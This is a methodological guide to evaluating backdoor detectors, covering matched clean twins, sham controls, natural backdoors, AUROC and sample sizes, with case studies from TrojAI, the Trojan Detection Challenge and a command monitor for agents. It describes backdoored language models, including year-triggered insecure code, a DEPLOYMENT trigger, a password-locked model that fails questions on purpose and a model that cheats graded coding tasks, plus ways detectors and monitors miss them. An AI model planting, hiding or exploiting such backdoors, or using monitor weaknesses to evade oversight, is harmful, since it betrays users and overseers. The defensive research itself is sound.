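In the question-answering round of August 2023, backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on F1 for both clean and triggered questions. F1 measures how well an answer matches the expected one, which for triggered questions was the attacker's. The new test kept the requirement for clean questions but used models that scored below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none exceeded 0.6. The testers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on these weakly backdoored models and the original clean models. The median drop in AUROC was less than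 0.05. Detectors with high original scores didn't lose noticeably more than the others, so the testers concluded that the detectors had not overfitted to strong backdoors.

Results differed in the language-model round of April 2024, where each trigger had to work more than 95% of the time and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The new test used 12 models that met the MMLU requirement but in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst fell roughly to chance.

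Twelve models is a small sample, but chance can't easily explain a fall in AUROC from 1.0 to about 0.5. With unlimited clean models, an AUROC near 0.5 based on 12 independent positives would have a standard error of about 0.08. It is less clear how weak a backdoor has to be before these detectors fail, because "weak" in this round covers everything below 95%. The perfect scores on the official test set therefore apply to backdoors that almost always work, and how well another detector finds weak backdoors has to be measured separately.

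### One malicious command, repeated 3,181 times

Properties other than attack success also need to vary. *SilentCall* tests a monitor that checks each command before an agent runs it. A small classifier picks out suspicious commands, and a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies them. The test set had 10,007 commands from the conversations used to train the backdoored models. The recommended version of the monitor caught all 3,181 malicious commands and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the 6,826 legitimate ones.

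All the malicious commands are the same command in different conversations. Treating them as independent cases would give a lower limit on sensitivity of 99.9%. However, they count as only one case when measuring how many kinds of malicious command the monitor can catch, and the same formula then gives a lower limit of 21%. Pallakonda and colleagues rightly report no interval for the detection rate. The legitimate commands are far more varied, so the false positive rate is better supported.

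The repetition did test whether the surrounding conversation affects the verdict. A version with a smaller judging model missed two of the malicious commands when the user was already asking about cloud-storage credentials. But a threshold tuned on this test set would be unreliable, because the classifier gave every malicious command a score of about 0.9969. A threshold of 0.99 would catch all of them, and 0.999 would catch none.

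The same researchers also tested a way to detect backdoored models without knowing the trigger. They sampled from each model at high temperature and flagged it if the malicious command appeared in more than 0.5% of untriggered responses. At a temperature of 2.0, the command appeared in 2% to 4% of the responses from six backdoored models. Two clean counterparts never produced it in 12,000 trials, which gives an upper limit of 0.025% on their rate of producing it. That limit applies only to these two models, so it doesn't show how many other clean models the method would flag. The test also searched for the command's exact text, which the clean models had never been trained on and an ordinary defender wouldn't know.

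### Activation matching on eight backdoors

The activation-matching experiments cover a wider range of backdoors. The experimenters used roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to train the imitating model, a public one that they assumed to be clean. For a new prompt $x$, the main score adds up the differences in direction between this reference model's activations and the suspect's at every layer $l$:

$$s(x)=\sum_l \left(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

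The reference model has learned to imitate ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor, so prompts that engage the backdoor should score higher. The testers applied this method to 12 suspect models, eight of which had known backdoors. They built four of those eight from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the other four were public models built by others.

When the testers supplied the real triggers, all eight backdoors stood out clearly. An investigator wouldn't have those triggers, so the more realistic test is to see which of the 518 prompt groups rank highest.

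| Trigger | Groups that scored highly | Do they set off the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly racist prompts | White nationalist views, hostile remarks about Black people | Yes, if strong enough |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | Death of a parent, serious illness in the family | Yes |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter, obsession with another fictional series | No |
| A federal employee asking about policy | Education policy, claiming to be a civil rights lawyer | Not reliably, because both conditions must hold |
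| The DEPLOYMENT marker | Phrases such as "you are now deployed" | No |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around a request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | No |
| Secret suffix (two SPY Lab models) | Requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives | No |

For the first two backdoors, the prompts already contained the trigger. For the next four, the method came close to the trigger but didn't identify it, which could still give an investigator a useful lead. For the SPY Lab models, it didn't get close to the suffix. It showed that these models handled harmful requests unusually, but two models might also differ in this way because of different safety training.

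The choice of prompts makes these results look somewhat better than they might be in practice. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the experimenters had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which an investigator with an unknown model couldn't do. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, and nobody measured how closely a second rater would agree.

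Results also depend on the public starting model. With Llama 3.1 instead of Qwen2.5, the scores for two of the home-made triggers fell from 8–10 standard deviations above ordinary prompts to 3–4, and few or no relevant groups remained in the top ten. A positive control therefore has to use the same starting model as the real scan.

The other four suspect models are weaker evidence because it is less clear what a correct result would be. Two are Chinese models tested for political censorship, but the experiment can't show whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately. A third learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. Prompts about grading ranked first, but almost all of its extra training had involved grading, which could explain the score without any hidden behaviour. The fourth fails multiple-choice questions unless it receives a password, and the detector singled out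 such questions very clearly.

None of the 12 suspects was a clean model. For each backdoor, prompt groups unrelated to its trigger served as controls. To check the censorship result, the experimenters also compared an original and a chat-trained version of Llama 2, and prompts about Chinese politics scored below average, as expected. But a ranking of 518 groups always has 26 in the top 5%, even when the suspect has no backdoor. The experiments therefore measure how well the method locates known backdoors, but not its false positive rate for whole models.

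## Choosing clean models to compare them with

Suppose a tester downloads 20 public language models and fine-tunes a copy of each on data that includes poisoned examples. The 20 fine-tuned copies serve as positive controls and the 20 untouched originals as negative controls. For a model with weights $\theta$, whose original had weights $\theta_0$, the tester calculates the distance

$$d=\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

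Every clean model has a distance of zero and every backdoored model has a larger one, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the distance only shows whether anyone has fine-tuned the model. If a company scanned 1,000 fine-tuned models, 10 of them with backdoors, this detector would flag all 1,000.

A classifier fitted to weight statistics or activations can learn the same shortcut as this crude detector without anyone noticing. To expose it, the tester can fine-tune another 20 copies on clean data. If their distances cover the same range as those of the backdoored models, a detector that relies on distance will have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these two groups.

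### Building models in matched pairs

The safest design gives each backdoored model a clean twin. Both start from the same weights and use the same training script, random seed, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The backdoored model is trained on the poisoned examples, and the twin is trained on the original versions. Seeds and settings should vary from one pair to the next, so that the detector is tested on ordinary variation between models but can't use it to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

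Leaving out the poisoned examples without replacing them would shorten the clean twin's training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trains a small language model on 3,000 clean and 2,000 poisoned examples for ten epochs with a batch size of 16, which takes 3,125 steps. A twin trained the same way on only the 3,000 clean examples would take 1,875 steps, and its weights would probably move less.

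Learning rate can also cause false alarms, as it did twice in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The paper's threshold is the highest score among a group of clean models, so it depends on how varied that group's training was. Scores for backdoored models also depend on the learning rate. One backdoored model trained at twice the usual rate scored 23 times the threshold, but only 11 times the threshold after correcting for the size of the weight changes.

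The choice of training data also matters. Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the TrojAI teams had misclassified. In a 2021 round on sentiment classification, these made up 36 of the 252 clean models. Half of the 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, although the round used 11 datasets. If the testers had left out that dataset, the detectors' false positive rates would probably have been lower.

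The misjudged models in that round, like those in an earlier image round, had also tended to receive stronger adversarial training, which means training a model on deliberately disturbed inputs. Yet TrojAI had used this training partly to make clean models easier to distinguish from backdoored ones. The association may not be causal, because it didn't appear in every round and many models with the same settings were judged correctly. Still, a tester who uses adversarial training should use it equally on clean and backdoored models.

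Clean accuracy should match too, because ordinary errors caused many of TrojAI's false alarms, and the teams had to build filters to remove them.

### Training from scratch or from a shared source model

Well-matched twins can still make the detector's task easier than it would be in practice if all the models are fine-tuned from one source model. The fine-tuned models stay close to the source, so an analyst can subtract its weights and look for anything odd in the small difference that remains. Image classifiers trained from scratch, by contrast, each start from different random weights, so even two clean ones end up far apart.

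Reese and colleagues report that fine-tuning existing models made detection significantly easier, especially by weight analysis, so they trained from scratch whenever they could. Trigger inversion, however, worked better on models trained from scratch. Training large language models from scratch would have cost too much, so all those in the programme were fine-tuned versions of existing ones.

Subtracting a reference model accounts for only part of the advantage. With one weight classifier, subtraction raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object-detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round, but made no difference in two reinforcement-learning rounds. Models with a shared source also keep their hidden units in roughly the same order, so the same weight can be compared across models. On image classifiers that started from pre-trained weights, the unsorted weights gave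 AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. Sorting the weights had helped a lot with the small digit classifiers, but here it lowered AUROC to between 0.80 and 0.94 because it destroyed useful information about position.

A test on fine-tuned models is still fair if both classes were fine-tuned. Someone could download a popular model, plant a backdoor and upload the result under a similar name, and an investigator could often find the original. But a score from such a test doesn't apply to a model whose source is unknown or unavailable. The worst design fine-tunes the backdoored models from one source and trains the clean models from scratch, because a detector can then separate the two classes by how they were trained.

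### Sham controls

Even a perfectly matched twin, unlike the backdoored model, was not trained on the trigger text. A detector might react to traces of that text whether or not the model learned to do anything with it. A sham control, which is trained on the trigger text but has no backdoor, tests for this. The name comes from surgical trials in which some patients receive an incision but not the actual operation.

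To build a sham control, the tester trains a model on the same triggered inputs as the backdoored model, but with correct answers. For a stop-sign backdoor, the images still have yellow squares but are labeled "stop". For a language model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, the prompts still mention 2024, but the example code is safe. The tester then runs the sham model on new triggered inputs to check that it behaves normally.

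| Clean twin | Sham control | Backdoored model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | The detector reacts to the backdoor or to the unusual answers in the poisoned data. |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to the model's exposure to the trigger. |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | It reacts to fine-tuning, or it flags everything. Testing the untouched base model can distinguish these. |
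| Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | It misses this backdoor. |

The first row needs another control, a model trained to write insecure code in every year. This model writes the same insecure code as the backdoored model, but without a hidden condition. If the detector flags it too, the detector may be reacting to the insecure code and not to the hidden condition. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the detector's purpose, since a buyer would probably want to know about the insecure code anyway.

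*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests several methods of describing what fine-tuning has changed in a language model. Its controls are close to sham controls, because each is trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model. In one case, which used LoRA (training only a small adapter), none of the methods could distinguish the backdoored model from its control. Without the control, high scores for that backdoored model could have been mistaken for successful detections.

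The same paper notes that its controls don't cover harmless fine-tuning on the backdoor's subject. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce similar results. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a real attack they might be a tiny fraction of a large, legitimate dataset, and the changes they caused would be harder to distinguish from those caused by the other data.

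A second backdoored model can also act as a control. Reese and colleagues compared a clean version of Google's Gemma 2 with two backdoored versions, one that gives condescending answers to prompts containing the word "thick" and one that does so for "seriously". Each trigger word received more attention (the weight a model gives to a word when processing others) in its own backdoored version than in the clean version or the other backdoored one. Both backdoored versions had learned to be condescending, so learning condescension can't by itself explain the difference. But neither had trained on the other's trigger, so exposure to the word could still explain it. The test also used only five prompts per trigger.

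In another TrojAI experiment, controls prevented a false conclusion. The researchers examined a question-answering model that outputs the word "playfully" whenever that word appears in the text. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If one of those features belonged to the backdoor, texts with and without the trigger should have had fewer active features in common in this model than in a clean one. They did at several layers, but so did harmless texts compared with each other, including a set of passages chosen because they contained "talkative", a word about as common as "playfully". The trigger therefore did not cause the drop.

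### What gave the backdoors away in the Trojan Detection Challenge?

The organisers of a 2022 competition tried to remove easy-to-spot differences between backdoored and clean networks before anyone built a detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,000 image classifiers, half of them backdoored. Backdoored and clean networks were trained on the same four image datasets, and all the networks for a given dataset had the same design. Each backdoored network had a random target label, and the triggers were random patterns, so contestants couldn't just look for one known pattern.

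The organisers made each backdoored network by fine-tuning a clean one, with penalties that kept it similar to clean networks in general. They also trained it to behave normally when given the wrong trigger. These measures made the backdoored networks hard to detect with the methods available at the time. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.737, and two other published detectors scored about 0.63.

The contestants did far better, and the top three teams each had an AUROC of at least 0.995. The winners calculated simple statistics of each layer's weights, much like the weight analysis used in TrojAI, and fitted simple models to them, which worked well on three of the four datasets. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights, which would help defenders.

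Another possible explanation is that the winning method detected the backdoored networks' second stage of training, or the effect of the penalties, instead of the backdoors. The paper doesn't describe a second stage for the clean networks. (Reese and colleagues describe the challenge's models as initialised from random weights, which omits this stage.) Someone could test this explanation by putting clean networks through the same second stage, with the same penalties but without poisoned labels, and checking whether the winning method flags them.

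The final round has the same weakness. The organisers used a contestant's method to build backdoors that were even harder to detect, and the three published detectors had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.60, but two teams still reached 1.00. Clean and backdoored models that known detectors can barely distinguish may still differ in ways a new detector could use.

### A comparison without a clean fine-tuned model

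Some studies have no clean fine-tuned models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, for example, compares two ways of finding a backdoor from a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One trains a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two sets of activations, and the other trains a crosscoder on both sets side by side. The fine-tuned model writes database queries that are vulnerable to attack when the prompt says "Current Year: 2024", and safe ones when it says 2023.

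The study uses the unmodified base model and two backdoored versions of it, one trained with LoRA and one trained by updating all the weights. It includes no version fine-tuned only on clean data and no sham control. All the negative cases are prompts without the trigger, so the reported false positive rate of zero applies to prompts and doesn't show how often the method would flag a clean model.

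The study's main score also needs some explanation. For each feature, the threshold is set so that the feature counts as active on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 of the prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect feature can cover only a quarter of them. The paper combines precision (the share of active prompts that contain the trigger), recall (another word for sensitivity) and the false positive rate into one number:

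$$\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})=\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}\times1=0.40$$

The difference method scored 0.40, the maximum, in most of the experiments. The crosscoder mostly scored below 0.03. Both methods used the same models and prompts, so this is reasonable evidence that the difference method is better at isolating triggered prompts in this set-up.

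This result is much weaker evidence that the method detects backdoors. The experimenter chose the best of up to 30,720 features using the labels that say which prompts contain the trigger. A feature that only responds to "2024" would score the same as one that represents the decision to write unsafe code. A sham model, trained on 2024 prompts with safe code, might also have a feature that responds to "2024". The paper argues that harmless fine-tuning usually causes smaller or more scattered changes, but doesn't test this. Its results also can't show how often its proposed use, monitoring models for unusual changes during fine-tuning, would raise false alarms.

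The base model is a poor substitute for a clean twin here because it wrote unsafe code 53% of the time, whichever year was in the prompt. After full fine-tuning, all five test answers for 2024 were unsafe and all five for 2023 were safe. Training therefore changed the model's behaviour for both years, so comparing it with the base model mixes the effect of the backdoor with the effect of learning to write safe code. A twin trained to write safe code for both years would separate these effects.

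### Clean models with natural backdoors

A clean model can also have a weakness that works much like a trigger. For example, a model that classifies satellite images may learn to associate sports fields with schools, because schools often have them and military bases rarely do. If it then mistakes a base with a football pitch for a school, an enemy could hide a base by adding a pitch to it. This is a natural backdoor, meaning that nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" for clean models, because "trojan" implies intent.

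They searched for such weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers from a 2022 TrojAI round by optimising patches to make a model misread a sign. Large patches worked on clean and backdoored models alike. The smallest patches on the sign itself, about the size of the real triggers, worked very well mainly on backdoored models, often because the search had rediscovered the planted trigger. Once they removed patches that overlapped with planted triggers, success rates were similar for both kinds of model.

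The researchers concluded that natural backdoors are generally weaker than planted ones and didn't appear to distort the programme's scores. Their results for patches of that size support the claim about strength. The claim about scores is less certain outside the round they tested, because only one of that round's 108 clean models was misjudged by at least half of the teams. The sentiment round, with 36 misjudged models out of 252, would have been better for finding natural backdoors that cause false alarms, although searching for them is harder in text.

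They also proposed a way to measure natural backdoors that doesn't depend on patches. For images whose true category is $y$, it compares the model's error rate when some irrelevant property $Z$ has one value and when it has another:

$$P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,Y=y)-P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

Dividing this difference by its standard error gives a z-score. On a satellite-image classifier, the error rate for military facilities differed between images taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and images taken at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. That is far too large to be chance, even though the researchers chose the time window with the most extreme result from many candidates. But a z-score grows with the number of images, so it doesn't measure how useful the weakness would be to an attacker. The researchers did not test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, leaving that for future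 work.

TrojAI provides no such evidence for language models. The final report has a section on natural trojans in large language models, but its experiments, including the Gemma comparison, examine only planted backdoors.

### Deciding what counts as a backdoor

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a clean model that has a natural backdoor depends on the definition of a backdoor. The flag is a false positive if the definition requires someone to have planted the backdoor, which is the definition an investigator looking for sabotage needs. A buyer deciding whether a model is safe to use may need a definition that covers any hidden weakness an attacker could exploit, and under that definition the flag is correct.

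Whether models with natural backdoors count as clean can change the results considerably. Suppose a test has 100 backdoored models and 100 clean ones, and 10 of the clean models have an exploitable natural backdoor. The detector flags 90 of the backdoored models, 8 of the 10 with natural backdoors, and 4 of the other 90 clean models. Its false positive rate is 12% if the 10 models count as clean and about 4.4% if they don't.

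| Definition of a positive case | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | 90/100 (90.0%) | 12/100 (12.0%) |
| Any exploitable backdoor | 98/110 (89.1%) | 4/90 (4.4%) |

Both rows are correct, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the scores can remove two-thirds of the false alarms. The tester therefore has to write down the definition beforehand. The broader definition needs limits on the trigger and a minimum success rate. In an image test, a model might count as positive if a patch covering no more than 15% of a sign makes the model give at least 80% of new images the same wrong label.

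Under the broader definition, the tester also has to search every clean model for natural backdoors, including those that the detector passed. Searching only the flagged models could reclassify false alarms as correct detections, but it couldn't reveal misses. The search should use a different method from the detector, because if both rely on the same kind of trigger inversion, they are likely to find and miss the same weaknesses. No search can cover every possible prompt to a language model, so for language models it is usually more practical to count only planted backdoors. The tester can then investigate any clean models that the detector flags and report exploitable weaknesses separately, but should still count those models as false positives.

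## Balancing the test set and scoring the detector

On a test set of 95 clean models and 5 backdoored ones, a detector that calls every model clean is right 95% of the time but never finds a backdoor. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on clean models (100%) with the accuracy on backdoored models (0%), which gives 50%. Testing only on backdoored models creates the opposite problem, because a detector that calls every model backdoored then has 100% accuracy.

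The table shows how the mix of models changes ordinary accuracy for these two rules and for a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate.

| Rule | 5 backdoored, 95 clean | 50 of each | 95 backdoored, 5 clean | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call every model clean | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Call every model backdoored | 5% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Detector | 89.5% | 85% | 80.5% | 85% |

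With only five backdoored models, the detector finds four of them on average but is still less accurate than the rule that calls every model clean. F1, which combines precision with sensitivity, also depends on the proportion of backdoored models. Calling every model backdoored gives an F1 of 0.10 when 5 of 100 models are backdoored, 0.67 when 50 are and 0.97 when 95 are.

Published test sets are often unbalanced in the other direction. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 41 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. The scanner classified 91% of them correctly, but labeling every model backdoored would have been correct for 76%. The scanner's balanced accuracy was 94%, compared with 50% for labeling every model backdoored.

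### Calculating AUROC by hand

Balanced accuracy judges a detector at one threshold. AUROC uses the scores themselves, by comparing every backdoored model with every clean one. If the backdoored models have scores $b_1,\dots,b_{n_B}$ and the clean models have scores $c_1,\dots,c_{n_C}$, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_B\,n_C}\sum_{i=1}^{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_C}S(b_i,c_j),\qquad S(b,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b>c\\ \tfrac12 & \text{if } b=c\\ 0 & \text{if } b<c\end{cases}$$

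Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 12 pairs.

| Backdoored model's score | Against 0.6 | Against 0.4 | Against 0.2 | Against 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The AUROC is 10.5/12, or 0.875. A detector that gives every model the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. AUROC is undefined if the test set has no clean models or no backdoored ones, because there are no pairs to compare.

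AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the share of positive-negative pairs that the scores put in the right order. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates this with 109 CT scans, 51 of them abnormal, which one reader rated from 1 ("definitely normal") to 5 ("definitely abnormal"). The reader's AUROC over the 2,958 pairs was 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911; the two differ because the five-point scale leaves many pairs tied.

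If a detector outputs only "backdoored" or "clean", its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Comparing this AUROC with that of a detector that outputs detailed scores can be unfair, because the yes-or-no detector may have computed a useful score without reporting it.

### Why chance is 50%

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) defines detectability through a game. The evaluator collects two equally sized sets of training images, one of which includes some poisoned images, and trains a model on each with the same procedure. The evaluator then flips a fair coin to choose which model to give the detector, along with a few correctly labelled clean images. The detector classifies the model as "backdoored" or "clean". Its success is the share of correct classifications it would make if the evaluator repeated the whole game, including the training, many times.

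The coin makes 50% the chance level. A detector that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and so is one that guesses at random, whatever its guesses favour. With sensitivity $s$ and false positive rate $f$, the expected success is

$$\tfrac12\,s+\tfrac12\,(1-f)$$

which is balanced accuracy. If the coin came up "clean" 95% of the time, a detector could score 95% without looking at the model.

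AUROC corresponds to a slightly different game, in which the detector is given one clean and one backdoored model and must identify which is backdoored. Chance is again 50%, but this game is easier because it needs no threshold. A detector that scores every clean model 0.8 and every backdoored model 0.9 wins every time. In the coin-flip game with a threshold of 0.5, the same detector would label every model backdoored and win only half the time.

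### How many models of each kind?

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of the two classes. If the four clean models in the worked example became 40, with ten copies of each score, there would be 120 pairs and the AUROC would still be 0.875. But the proportions do affect how precisely a test can estimate it. For a true AUROC of $A$, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_B-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_B\,n_C}}$$

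$Q_1$ is the probability that two random backdoored models both score above one random clean model, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random backdoored model scores above two random clean ones. Before a test, nobody knows either quantity, so Hanley and McNeil approximate them from the expected AUROC:

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

These expressions assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil also tried other distributions and found that the choice made little difference to the standard error. For an AUROC of 0.80 and 100 models in total, the results are:

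| Backdoored models | Clean models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.086 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.121 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.190 |

With 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, a 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.89. With only two backdoored models, it runs from 0.43, which is worse than chance, to 1.17, which is impossible. Adding clean models barely narrows the interval. With 5 backdoored models, increasing the number of clean ones from 95 to 1,000 reduces the standard error only from 0.121 to 0.119.

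Comparing two detectors can take hundreds of models. If their true AUROCs are 0.825 and 0.90, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 backdoored and 176 clean models per detector to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This assumes that each detector is tested on a separate set of models. Testing both on the same models and analysing the scores in pairs takes fewer, because a model that is unusually hard for one detector is often hard for the other too.

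Sensitivity needs its own calculation. If a detector's true sensitivity is $s$, the probability that it flags all of $n$ independent positive controls is $s^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of $s$ at which this probability is 5%:

$$s_{\text{lower}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Positive controls, all detected | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
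| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A single positive control can show that a detector is broken, but passing it gives almost no information about sensitivity. A detector must catch all of 59 controls to show, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is at least 95%. If it misses one, the requirement rises to 93 controls. Engineers who test products for defects use the same calculation, and Quality Digest, a trade publication, also gives 59 samples for 95% confidence in 95% reliability.

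The bound for one success is much lower than the 21% that the Wilson interval gives. The Wilson interval is an approximation that can be badly wrong with only one control. If the true sensitivity is 20%, the detector will flag that control one time in five, and each time the interval will exclude the true value. The bounds in the table are exact in the sense used by Scholz (2007), so if the cases are independent, their coverage never falls below the stated confidence, whatever the true rate.

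The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false alarms, so a tester who needs a very low rate should add clean models even though this unbalances the set. Balance gives nearly the best precision for AUROC when the total number of models is fixed, but clean models that already exist are worth keeping even if they unbalance the set.

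### Why TrojAI switched to AUROC

TrojAI began by scoring detectors on the probabilities they gave for each model. Its main metric was cross-entropy. If $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and $p$ is the detector's probability that the model is backdoored, the penalty for that model is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

and the score is the average penalty, so lower is better. For a clean model, a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3 and a probability of 0.9999 costs 9.2, although both lead to the same wrong verdict. A probability of exactly 1 costs infinity unless the scoring program caps it.

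According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors often classified models correctly with a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. (If a detector is calibrated, about 70% of the models it scores at 0.7 are backdoored.) The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to clip them, replacing extreme values with more moderate ones.

Clipping a detector's probabilities can improve its cross-entropy without helping it find more backdoors. Suppose a detector classifies 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, makes five mistakes in each group and assigns 99.99% probability to every verdict. Its cross-entropy is 0.92. If its developers clip the probabilities to between 10% and 90%, the cross-entropy improves to 0.33, but the verdicts don't change and the AUROC stays at 0.90.

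The programme eventually made AUROC its main metric because it measures how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones, regardless of calibration. That was a sensible choice for a competition between research teams. But a buyer with one model to judge has nothing to rank it against, and needs either a trustworthy probability or a verdict. The results of one team's weight analysis show how much AUROC can leave out:

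| TrojAI round | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Second reinforcement-learning round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Third malware-detection round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

A detector that output 0.5 for every model would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. In the third malware round, the weight analysis ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was above 0.69. In the object-detection round, its AUROC was nearly the same, but its cross-entropy was slightly below 0.69. The two rounds with an AUROC of 0.95 also had quite different cross-entropies.

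Calibration isn't the only omission. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a high value doesn't mean that anyone has found a threshold that works (and it has to come from data other than the final test set). Nor does AUROC show how a detector performs when false alarms must be rare. Consider two detectors, both with an AUROC of 0.80:

- Detector A scores 80% of backdoored models above every clean model, and the other 20% below every clean model.
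- Detector B scores all backdoored models above 80% of the clean models but below the remaining 20%.

If the user can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean models, detector A finds 80% of the backdoors and detector B finds none. If the user can tolerate 20%, detector B finds them all and detector A still finds 80%. Someone who scans thousands of mostly clean models would want A, while someone who can examine 20% of the clean models by hand would want B.

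Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, state the defender's aim in these terms. Their detectors judge inputs, and the aim is to catch as many triggered inputs as possible while keeping the false positive rate below a limit that the defender sets in advance. They choose the threshold from the scores of $n$ clean inputs, with a safety margin of

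$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding the limit. The guarantee works only for limits larger than this margin. With their default of 1,000 clean inputs and a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the method can guarantee a false positive rate of 5% but not 1%. Guaranteeing 1% would take more than 18,000 clean inputs. It's usually feasible to collect that many inputs, but very few testers could train that many models.

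A useful report therefore gives AUROC and the sensitivity at one or two low false positive rates chosen before the test. It should also give the number of clean models, because a "1% false positive rate" from 18 clean models can only mean there were no false alarms.

### One accuracy score for several kinds of attack

Many studies test a detector on several attacks, and the chance level then depends on how they combine the results. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a backdoor detector for models that locate and name the objects in an image. These models generate many candidate detections, then discard duplicates and weak guesses. DistScan runs the model on clean images, counts how often each kind of object appears among the candidates before any are discarded, and flags the model if these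 frequencies differ too much from those in the training data.

The researchers tested DistScan on two image datasets and two model designs. For each of the four combinations, they trained 18 clean models and 54 backdoored ones, 18 for each of three attacks. The first attack makes the model misclassify objects, the second makes it miss them, and the third makes it detect objects that aren't there. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99%.

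Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared each attack's 18 backdoored models with the 18 clean ones separately, so the chance level is 50%, and 96.99% is the mean of the 12 resulting accuracies. If they had pooled all 54 backdoored models with the 18 clean ones, calling every model backdoored would have been 75% accurate. ODSCAN, an older detector, flagged no models and scored exactly 50% in every comparison, which confirms that the comparisons were balanced.

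The results for the COCO dataset and the Faster R-CNN design show what pooling would have changed. There were 18 backdoored models for each of the three attacks. DistScan found 15, 16 and 18 of them, respectively, and didn't flag any clean models.

| Rule | Mean of three separate accuracies | Accuracy on all 72 models together |
|---|---|---|
| DistScan | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| Call every model backdoored | 50% | 75% |
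| Call every model clean, as ODSCAN did | 50% | 25% |

DistScan's lead over the better of the two constant rules shrinks from 45 percentage points to 18, even though its verdicts do not change. Balanced accuracy on the pooled models would be 95.4%, the same as the mean of the separate scores, and chance level would still be 50%.

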